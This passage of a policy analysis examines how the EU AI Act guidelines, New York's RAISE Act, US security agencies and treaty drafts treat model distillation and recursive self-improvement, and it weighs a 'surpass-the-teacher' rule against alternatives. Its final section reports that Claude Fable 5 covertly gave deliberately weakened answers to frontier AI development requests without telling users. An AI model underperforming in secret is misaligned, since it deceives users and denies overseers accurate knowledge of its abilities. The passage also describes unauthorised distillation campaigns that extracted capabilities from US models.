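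*Beyond Self-Consistency* (2026) describes a closely related method in which a model revises its answer several times and then learns to produce the improved version on its first attempt. In the idealised mathematics, the model's first attempt after n rounds of training matches the original model's attempt n + 1. After three rounds, for example, its first attempt matches the original model's fourth, and it can revise further from there. The gains shrink as its answers approach the best that revision can produce.

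Some researchers already use the bills' term, "recursive self-improvement", for their work. *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning* (2026) reports that a model with 14 billion weights rose from 21% to 66% on four mathematics contests after 30 training steps, then slipped to 65% by step 50. Its answers became more than four times as long over those 30 steps, so the model was learning to reason at greater length rather than to answer at once. Thinking mode was off in the tests, so some of the gain may be a skill the model already had. A structural exemption broad enough for Christiano's method could also cover this training if its teacher were a better-informed or slower version of the same model, even though no person judges the answers.

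## How do existing laws count distilled models and machine-made data?

Lawmakers in the European Union and New York have addressed distillation and synthetic data without considering whether a student model surpasses its teacher. The EU counts the computation used to generate a model's private training data, but not the computation used to train its teacher. New York adopted a clause on distilled models and removed it three months later. US security agencies are concerned that Chinese companies have used distillation without permission to take capabilities from American models.

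### How the EU counts a teacher's work

The EU's AI Act regulates general-purpose models based partly on how much computation was used to train them. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The provider, usually the company that develops such a model and puts it on the market, must document it and publish a summary of its training content. Above 10²⁵ FLOP, the Act presumes that a model is among the most advanced and poses a systemic risk. Its provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft.

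The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to impose fines. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later.

For the 10²⁵ threshold, providers must generally count all computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the computation a teacher used to generate training data that is not public. If a teacher generates 100 solutions and the developers keep the best 10, the computation for all 100 counts. Providers may leave out the computation used to train the teacher or a reward model. They may also leave out the computation used to generate publicly available synthetic data, because that data may be impossible to tell apart from other public text. But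 if a student starts from another model's weights, its provider must count the computation that produced those weights.

For example, training a teacher with 200 billion weights on about 16.7 trillion tokens takes 6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.67 × 10¹³), or about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is twice the systemic-risk threshold. Training a student with 8 billion weights on a trillion tokens of the teacher's text takes 4.8 × 10²² FLOP. The teacher needs 4 × 10²³ FLOP to write that text, at 2 FLOP per weight for each token. The table shows how the student's total compute depends on where its text and weights came from.

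| Student's text and starting weights | Counted in addition to the student's own training | Total FLOP | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private text, all kept; new weights | 4 × 10²³ for writing | 4.5 × 10²³ | No |
| Private text, 1 token in 10 kept; new weights | 4 × 10²⁴ for writing | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | No |
| Private text, 1 token in 25 kept; new weights | 10²⁵ for writing | 1.005 × 10²⁵ | Barely |
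| Public text; new weights | Nothing | 4.8 × 10²² | No |
| Private text, all kept; weights cut down from the teacher's | 4 × 10²³ for writing, 2 × 10²⁵ for the weights | 2.04 × 10²⁵ | Yes |

This calculation does not include the student's ability. Stricter filtering could push a student over the threshold even if it didn't improve the student. On a plain reading of the guidelines, a developer could also cut the total in the first row by about nine-tenths, without changing the student, by publishing the teacher's text before training on it.

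The lower threshold, 10²³ FLOP, counts only computation that directly changes the model's weights. The student's own training, at 4.8 × 10²² FLOP, is less than half of that. If its total computation also stayed below 10²⁵ FLOP, the student would count as a general-purpose model only if, exceptionally, it could still perform a wide range of tasks well.

A summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), gives a different rule, under which a distilled model's compute total must include the FLOP used to create the original. Every student of this teacher would then count as a general-purpose model. But the Commission's annex lets providers leave out the compute used to train a distillation teacher. DLA Piper's rule fits only models that reuse the original's weights, such as compressed copies.

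The European Commission added this exclusion after an earlier draft. *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (April 2025) did not mention distillation in its rules for counting computation. It required developers to count the computation used to generate synthetic data, even when another company's model generated it, and let them use reasonable estimates. These estimates are still hard to make, because a developer who buys a finished data set may not know the teacher model's size or how many answers the seller discarded. The final guidelines allow a 30% margin of error, which leaves the result in the third row of the table uncertain.

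The counting rules appear not to have changed since then. The Digital Omnibus, a regulation that amended the AI Act in July 2026, mainly postponed deadlines for high-risk systems. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), which describes the changes, still gives 10²³ FLOP as the threshold for general-purpose models.

### One model or several?

The European Commission treats everything a provider does to a model after its large pretraining run as part of the same model's lifecycle. If a provider put a model through a hundred rounds of training on checked answers, the Commission would therefore count one model whose total training compute keeps growing, and would have no separate teacher and student to compare.

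The rules are less clear when a company distils its own large model into a small one. The Commission defines "model" broadly because, it says, techniques such as distillation make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins. If the small model counted as further development of the large one, it could be subject to the large model's obligations whatever its own compute total.

Capability does matter when the EU decides which models pose a systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission can designate a model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. A provider above the threshold can argue that its model falls short of that level. Both cases compare the model with the best models available, which may or may not include its teacher.

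### New York's distillation clause

New York's RAISE Act, a state law on the safety of the most advanced models, originally defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. The definition also included any model distilled from such a model if the distillation itself cost more than $5 million in computing, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025.

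According to the National Law Review, "knowledge distillation" in the Act meant training a smaller model (the student) on a larger one (the teacher), or on text the teacher had produced, to give the student similar abilities. The student did not have to surpass its teacher. A student at least as large as its teacher was outside the clause, however much it improved. That would exclude the strong students in OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments and any model that trains on its own answers.

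The $5 million threshold would also have excluded cheap distillation. For example, the fine-tuning data for DeepSeek's six students cost about $10,000 to create. Even with the cost of fine-tuning added, the total would have been far below the threshold, so the students would have been excluded even if DeepSeek-R1 had been large enough to count as a frontier model. The clause was better suited to students that learn from a frontier model throughout a long, expensive pretraining run.

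Hochul signed an amended version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the amendment removed the distillation clause and the $100 million cost threshold, so the law now defines a frontier model by the amount of computation used to train it. The law's main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

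Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes a memorandum in which Governor Hochul objected that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The amendments addressed this by bringing the law into line with California's. Her objection did not single out distillation, and the amendments may have dropped the distillation clause only because California's definition had no equivalent.

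The change greatly affects small student models. By the usual estimate, a model with 8 billion weights would have to train on about 2,000 trillion tokens to reach 10²⁶ operations, more than 50 times as many as Qwen3's training set contains. A small student will therefore almost never count as a frontier model under New York law, even if it was distilled from the most capable model.

### Distillation as taking capability

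Toner (2026), an AI policy researcher, told a Senate committee in April that the practice at the centre of the dispute between the United States and China is technically ordinary distillation from a teacher's text. The disagreement is about permission. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reported what they called distillation attacks by Chinese companies, and Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges involving DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that the White House made a similar accusation in April.

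In September, three US security agencies named more companies. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) lists Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI as well as the three companies that Anthropic had identified. The agencies accept that distillation is a legitimate and useful research technique, but they allege that the six companies broke the American developers' terms of use by taking billions of tokens from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, probably with the Chinese government's awareness. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agencies also listed the American models that each company targeted.

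The advisory warns companies and recommends defences, but it does not make distillation illegal. Reuters reported in November that distillation is common and not itself against the law, although OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. If so, a developer can break a contract by training on a teacher's answers even if the same training with another teacher would be acceptable. For example, NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3.5 Super on solutions from Moonshot's Kimi K3, and the training calculation is the same whether or not the teacher's owner has agreed.

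China's embassy in Washington denied the accusations made in the spring, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. Reuters reported that in talks in July, Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique. According to a commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai, the United States has extended an older story about stolen intellectual property to distillation, and export controls and sanctions are likely to target models and algorithms more directly as a result.

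DeepSeek's account of its training also conflicts with the agencies' account. The agencies say that DeepSeek ran organised campaigns to train its V3 and R1 models. DeepSeek has said that answers from OpenAI's models reached its base model through ordinary web pages, and that it did not add them deliberately. Records of where the training text came from could settle this, but the model's scores cannot, because a student model could learn the same skill either way.

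Sources also disagree about how much the Chinese companies gained. An unnamed American official told Reuters that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The agencies object that distillation shortens a competitor's development time and lowers its costs, which it can do even if the student model remains well behind its teacher.

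### What records of ancestry and inputs miss

The EU's count, New York's former clause and the US accusations all depend mainly on which models taught a model, whose weights it started from and how much computation went into it. Developers can record most of this before training ends. The European Commission expects providers to estimate their total computation before the large pretraining run begins, when there is no student model yet to compare with its teacher. It expects them to notify it within two weeks if the estimate is above 10²⁵ FLOP.

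Such records are limited because inputs can be a poor guide to the result. A strong model can learn from a weaker one, as GPT-4 did when it was trained on labels from a model at the level of GPT-2. In the experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a student model did about as well with text from a model with 1 billion weights as with text from a model with 27 billion. If both models generated the same amount of private text, the EU's method would count 27 times as much computation for the larger model's text. New York's clause would have ignored both, because neither was a frontier model.

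Fine-tuning can add a lot of capability with very little computation. Under the EU guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on a provider's obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training computation. Pretraining a Qwen model with 32 billion weights on 18 trillion tokens takes about 3.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Fine-tuning it for one pass over DeepSeek's roughly 800,000 samples would take about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP, even if each sample were 10,000 tokens long. That is less than a thousandth of the original computation, yet DeepSeek's student model scored 72.6% on AIME 2024 after this kind of training. DLA Piper also reports that it has seen fine-tuning quickly change what open models can do with far less than a third of the original computation.

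A model's ancestry can also be indirect. The agencies accuse Moonshot of training on American models' answers. If Kimi K3 was trained this way, Nemotron 3.5 Super may have learned from Claude or GPT through it, and NVIDIA's records would show only Kimi K3. A law that relied on ancestry would have to specify how many generations of teacher models a developer must trace.

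## Should the rule depend on whether the student surpasses the teacher?

Under the *surpass-the-teacher test*, a law would count AI-made training input as AI improving AI only if the student ended up more capable than its teacher. None of the bills, treaty drafts and laws described above contains this rule. It has an obvious appeal, but it would be a poor basis for a ban, because developers largely control which model counts as the teacher, and because a student's lead is weak evidence of what the teacher contributed. It would be better used to decide which training runs to examine.

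### The case for the test

The test permits ordinary compression, so a company could keep distilling large models into small, cheap ones. DeepSeek did this with DeepSeek-R1, and all six students scored below their teacher.

The rule also limits growth in capability directly. If no student may be more capable than its teacher, no model in a chain of students can be more capable than the first teacher, however long the chain is. Limits on computation cannot guarantee this, because they become less effective as methods improve. But the rule applies only to what models learn from other models, so a developer could still build a more capable model by pretraining on human text alone.

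Growth is also what most supporters of a ban want to control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts improvement as recursive if the gains from one cycle add to the capacity for further gains, even if no single AI rewrites itself. A student that is better than its teacher at AI research could start such a process, while one that is worse at everything seems to contribute nothing to it.

Some researchers already compare student and teacher to judge whether a model's skills were merely transferred. Abdin and colleagues write in their phi-4 report that earlier Phi models largely distilled GPT-4. They treat phi-4's lead over GPT-4 on science and mathematics questions as evidence that their methods "go beyond distillation". They use the comparison to argue about where phi-4's skill came from and don't propose a law based on it.

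A student that only equals its teacher can still cross the Beijing red line. *Continually self-improving AI* instead compares how well the AI and its human developers can improve the AI. If engineers could raise a model's score by 5 points in a month and the model could keep raising its own by 6 points a month, it would meet the paper's definition, even if it remained weaker than people at most tasks.

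### A result that comes too late

Developers cannot be sure that a student will surpass its teacher until they have trained it. *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome (a lawyer’s take)*, a forum post, argues that a ban has to apply before the harm occurs. It points out that nuclear treaties set measurable limits, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium, instead of banning any weapon that might end humanity.

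The post is about bans on whatever could lead to human extinction, which would be worthless if enforced late. A student that surpasses its teacher is a much earlier warning, and its developer can still delete the weights. The developer could also test the student during training and stop training when it catches up with the teacher. In the household-task experiments, for example, regular tests would have detected the Gemma student's peak, which a single test at the end would have missed.

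The MIRI draft includes a power of this kind. Its technical body could demand copies of a partly trained model and order a pause if the model showed worrying capabilities. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but they also chose limits on computation because nobody can confidently predict what a new model will be able to do.

This uncertainty makes penalties hard to set. Prison would be harsh for a developer whose student turned out better than expected, and the lawyer's post warns that companies treat fines as a cost of doing business. An order to stop training avoids much of the problem, because the developer breaks the law only if it keeps training after the order.

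Regulators would also need to allow for chance differences in test scores. If they acted only when a student beat its teacher by more than 3 points, a developer whose students each gained 2.9 points could add 29 points over ten generations without breaking the rule. Comparing every student with the first teacher in the chain would prevent this, but it would require the ancestry records that the test was supposed to make unnecessary.

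### Who chooses the teacher?

A developer could avoid the test by adding a stronger teacher. If it bought a few thousand solutions from the best available model and named that model as the teacher, the student probably wouldn't surpass it. Nearly all the training data could still come from a weaker model that the student easily surpassed.

The law could instead forbid a student from surpassing any model that supplied its training data. Almost every new frontier model would then break the rule, because even a small model that had rephrased web pages for it would count as a teacher. RLHF Book's *Lecture 7* says that leading models now need synthetic data to reach the frontier, so their developers could not easily comply by using only human text.

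A compromise would count as teachers only the models that supplied at least 5% of the data, and compare the student with the strongest of them. That would make evasion more expensive, but a developer could still evade the rule by buying 5% of its data from a strong model.

Sometimes the teacher is made from the student itself. *RISE* (2026) does this by extending the most recent change to the student's weights. If reinforcement learning has just moved one weight from 0.50 to 0.54, extending the change by half gives the teacher a weight of 0.56. The student learns from this teacher, goes through more reinforcement learning and gets a new teacher made in the same way. The student could improve for many rounds while each new teacher stayed slightly ahead of it.

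In *Recursive Self-Improvement via On-Policy Distillation for Reasoning*, the teacher is the same model as the student, but with a verified solution in its prompt. The student is unlikely to outperform a teacher that is given the answer. The teacher also changes during training. Over 200 steps in one run, the probability of stopping after a wrong solution instead of continuing fell from 92.6% to 26.3% for the student and from 90.4% to 41.3% for the teacher. A rule that depends on surpassing the teacher would have to specify whether to compare the student with the teacher from the start or the end of training, and whether the teacher keeps the solution.

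Developers can also influence the verdict by choosing the test conditions. Microsoft reports that its Phi-4-reasoning model, given enough parallel attempts at the AIME 2025 mathematics exam, surpasses the single-attempt score of its teacher, o3-mini. A company advertising its student would choose that comparison, while one trying to avoid a ban would give the teacher many attempts too and might then declare the two models equal. Independent evaluators could set the conditions in advance, but they would still face the measurement problems described earlier.

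### What caused the lead?

A student can surpass its teacher for reasons unrelated to the teacher. Suppose a teacher scores 60, a student trained on its solutions scores 70, and an identical student trained without them scores 68. The first student beats the teacher by 10 points, but the teacher's solutions added only 2. Another student might score 58 with the same teacher's solutions and 40 without them. The solutions added 18 points, but a rule that requires the student to surpass the teacher would not count this gain because the student still scores below 60.

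DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter Qwen student resembles the second case, because it performed worse than DeepSeek-R1 but much better than the models trained from the same base with reinforcement learning alone.

*Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) describes a better comparison, intended for systems that learn how to improve their own training. The successor has to beat its parent, and researchers must also revise the same parent again, on the same budget but with its acquired knowledge frozen. The difference between the two revisions shows what that knowledge contributed.

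The equivalent for a student model is a second training run without the teacher's data, which could double the cost of a frontier model. Developers could run the comparison on smaller models, as NVIDIA did for some of its pretraining data, but the result might not hold at full size.

If growth is dangerous whatever causes it, as a supporter of the test might argue, then it is equally dangerous in models trained only on human text, which the test would allow. If two models had the same abilities and only one had been trained on a few rephrased web pages, it would make little sense to forbid only that one.

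A single gain also doesn't show that a self-amplifying process has begun. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* sets three conditions for recursive self-improvement: models can keep producing better models, each generation brings a larger gain than the last, and friction does not slow the process. According to the post, friction will probably keep progress closer to linear.

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) expresses a similar idea as a reproduction number, which determines whether AI's help with research produces ordinary acceleration or a self-amplifying process. In a simplified version, if each gain leads to another half as large, a first gain of 4 points is followed by gains of 2, 1 and so on, and the total never exceeds 8. If each gain is 1.2 times the last, the gains are 4, 4.8, 5.76 and so on, and the total has no limit. The student surpasses its teacher in every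 round of both processes, so the test gives the same result for both.

The reproduction number would be a better guide to the danger, but regulators can't use it yet. According to the same paper, current evaluations do not show how improving AI's research ability affects the productivity of later AI development.

### Weaker students in new hands

A student that is weaker than its teacher can still give someone a dangerous ability they didn't have before. Amodei argues that whether people can use an AI system for a cyberattack or a biological weapon depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. A student with 90% of its teacher's skill but without its safeguards could therefore be more dangerous than the teacher.

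Misuse can reasonably be left to its own laws, since a rule about AI improving AI doesn't have to deal with every danger. But weaker students can also speed up AI research. *Continually self-improving AI* attributes its results to quantity making up for lower quality. One example is a system that searched through more possible learning algorithms than human researchers could. A developer could use thousands of cheap students in such a search without any of them surpassing its teacher. The test would then miss the kind of acceleration that a ban is meant to prevent.

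### Five other rules

The simplest alternative is to exempt all AI-made training input. In *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement*, Pickering (2026) argues that models that generate data, rank answers or teach smaller models are doing "assisted optimization", because people still choose the goals and control the training. This reasoning supports an exemption, though the paper is not a legal proposal. An exemption would protect safety methods and require no capability tests. But Pickering's description fits less well as people hand over more of the work. The model in *Absolute Zero* chooses its own practice problems, and Claude agents have designed all the experiments in a research project. Pickering also expects models to drift when they train on their own output without reliable outside data, but a code executor or an answer key provides a reliable check.

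Lawmakers could instead forbid only students that exceed the best existing model. This would replace disputes about individual teachers with one baseline and let other developers catch up. However, the leading companies have stronger unreleased models, so a regulator would need access to them to set the baseline correctly. The rule would affect the leading company at almost every major release but hardly affect its weaker competitors. Since leading models depend on synthetic data, the rule would come close to stopping any advance beyond the best existing model.

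A rule based on the source of the training signal would forbid signals from a model's opinion and allow those from an outside check. Inspectors could often apply it by reading the training code, but it would exempt some of the most effective loops, such as the one that trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *The Self-Improvement Paradox* describes Crescent, a method in which a model writes mathematics questions, removes duplicates and trains on the most common of its own answers. The model's reasoning improves without outside supervision. The rule would forbid Crescent because the result depends entirely on the model's answers, even if a program counts them.

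Counting ancestry and computation, as the EU does, gives developers an estimate before training begins, but the count ignores how capable the student becomes.

The MIRI draft adds a list of permitted techniques. Before any run above 10²² FLOP, a developer would have to submit its training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would check on site that the code used only listed techniques, and both would have to approve the run in writing. The draft would also prohibit further training above 10²³ FLOP on models that existed before the agreement.

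Inspectors can apply such a list without predicting how capable the student will be. But the same technique can have very different results. On-policy distillation can compress a model, and it has also produced students that beat their teachers, so a list that included it would allow both. The list would not apply to small runs, such as the fine-tuning of DeepSeek's students.

### Six rules applied to six cases

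The table assumes that the pretraining case is a new frontier model that beats every existing one and uses more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The other students start below the frontier. The computation rule counts FLOP by the EU's method and, for illustration, forbids totals above 10²⁵. The last column assumes runs large enough for the MIRI draft's list to apply.

| Case | Surpass-the-teacher test | Exempt all AI-made input | Forbid beating the best model | Forbid signals from a model's opinion | Count ancestry and computation | Allow only listed techniques |
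|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed model | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden unless an outside check selects the text | Depends on the starting weights | Allowed if listed |
| Student that beats its teacher | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed | Depends on the signal | Allowed | Allowed if listed |
| Self-training on checked answers | Forbidden if the model improves | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed if listed |
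| AI preference labels | Depends on the judge | Allowed | Allowed | Forbidden | Allowed | Allowed if listed |
| Machine-written pretraining data | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden | Unclear | Forbidden | Forbidden because of its size |
| Iterated amplification | Depends on who counts as the teacher | Allowed | Allowed until it beats the best model | Unclear | Allowed until the total passes the limit | Allowed if listed |

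If the rule forbade a student from surpassing its teacher, a developer using self-training could comply only if the training failed, because the teacher is an earlier version of the same model. A similar problem arises with preference labels. A student trained by a much stronger judge will usually stay below it, but if the judge starts from the same checkpoint as the student, as in one of the experiments by Lee and colleagues, any overall improvement breaks the rule. The rule would therefore push developers towards the strongest teachers they could find, making them more dependent on the leading companies.

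It is unclear how the rule about a model's opinion applies to rephrased web pages, because the rewriting model supplies neither a verdict nor an outside check. The same is true of iterated amplification, because a person and copies of the model produce each answer together.

Lawmakers who need an answer before training starts have to rely on computation or a list of techniques. If they want to limit capability itself, the best existing model is a clearer baseline than the teacher, as long as independent evaluators can test unreleased models. The surpass-the-teacher test could still be used to require developers to notify the regulator and submit a model for testing when it beats all its main teachers. A smaller run without the teachers' data could help show where the gain came from. A mistake about which model was the teacher would then lead to an extra evaluation rather than make the student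 model illegal.

### Could the leading company simply abstain?

In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with hidden limits on its help with frontier AI development. Goldman (2026) reports in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that the model would give deliberately weakened answers to such requests without telling the user. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic. After strong criticism from researchers, the company apologised and said it would make the limits visible.

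Jeremy Howard (2026), who heads the research group Fast AI, responded by proposing the opposite rule. The company with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could use it. Howard wrote that "by definition, this means the frontier doesn't advance", and that the rule would also avoid a dangerous imbalance of power. He does not want a slowdown himself and would rather open up recursive self-improvement to as many people as possible. But he argued that a company that calls for a slowdown and has the best model should keep its own staff from using it.

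The frontier could still advance under this rule, because a student can surpass its teacher. Suppose company A's model scores 100 on some capability scale and company B's scores 90. B trains on the output of A's model and reaches 102. B must now abstain, but A can train on the output of B's model and reach 104. Both companies have followed the rule, and the frontier has risen by 4 points.

Experiments in which students beat their teachers show that the first step is possible on particular skills. They do not show that a competitor could regularly overtake the world's best model overall, and most distilled students are still weaker than their teachers. But B could also use A's model to reach the frontier without distillation, by having it write training software or design experiments and then pretraining a larger model on B's own data.

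A could also keep improving its model without using it. Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the recent doubling in Anthropic's rate of progress to AI assistance. Without that assistance, Anthropic would still have progressed about 1.2 times as fast as before. The estimate is very uncertain, and Anthropic, which commissioned it, withheld the most useful evidence from publication. The 1.2 figure also assumes the loss of all AI help, whereas Howard's rule would let A use every model except its best one.

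Howard's rule could still slow the leader and narrow its advantage, so his argument about the balance of power does not require frontier progress to stop. But the rule would need to cover unreleased models. Otherwise, a company could give up its top-ranked public model and keep working with a stronger private one.

Anthropic has since adopted a temporary form of abstention. According to the newsletter post *AI* (Parekh, 2026), the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve the next one. Amodei proposes that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Unlike Howard's rule, Anthropic's wait does not give competitors any right to use the model for frontier research.

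Howard's claim would be true only if lawmakers also banned any new model that exceeds the best existing one, however its developer trained it. That ban alone would stop the frontier from advancing, and the leading company's abstention would affect only how quickly the others caught up.
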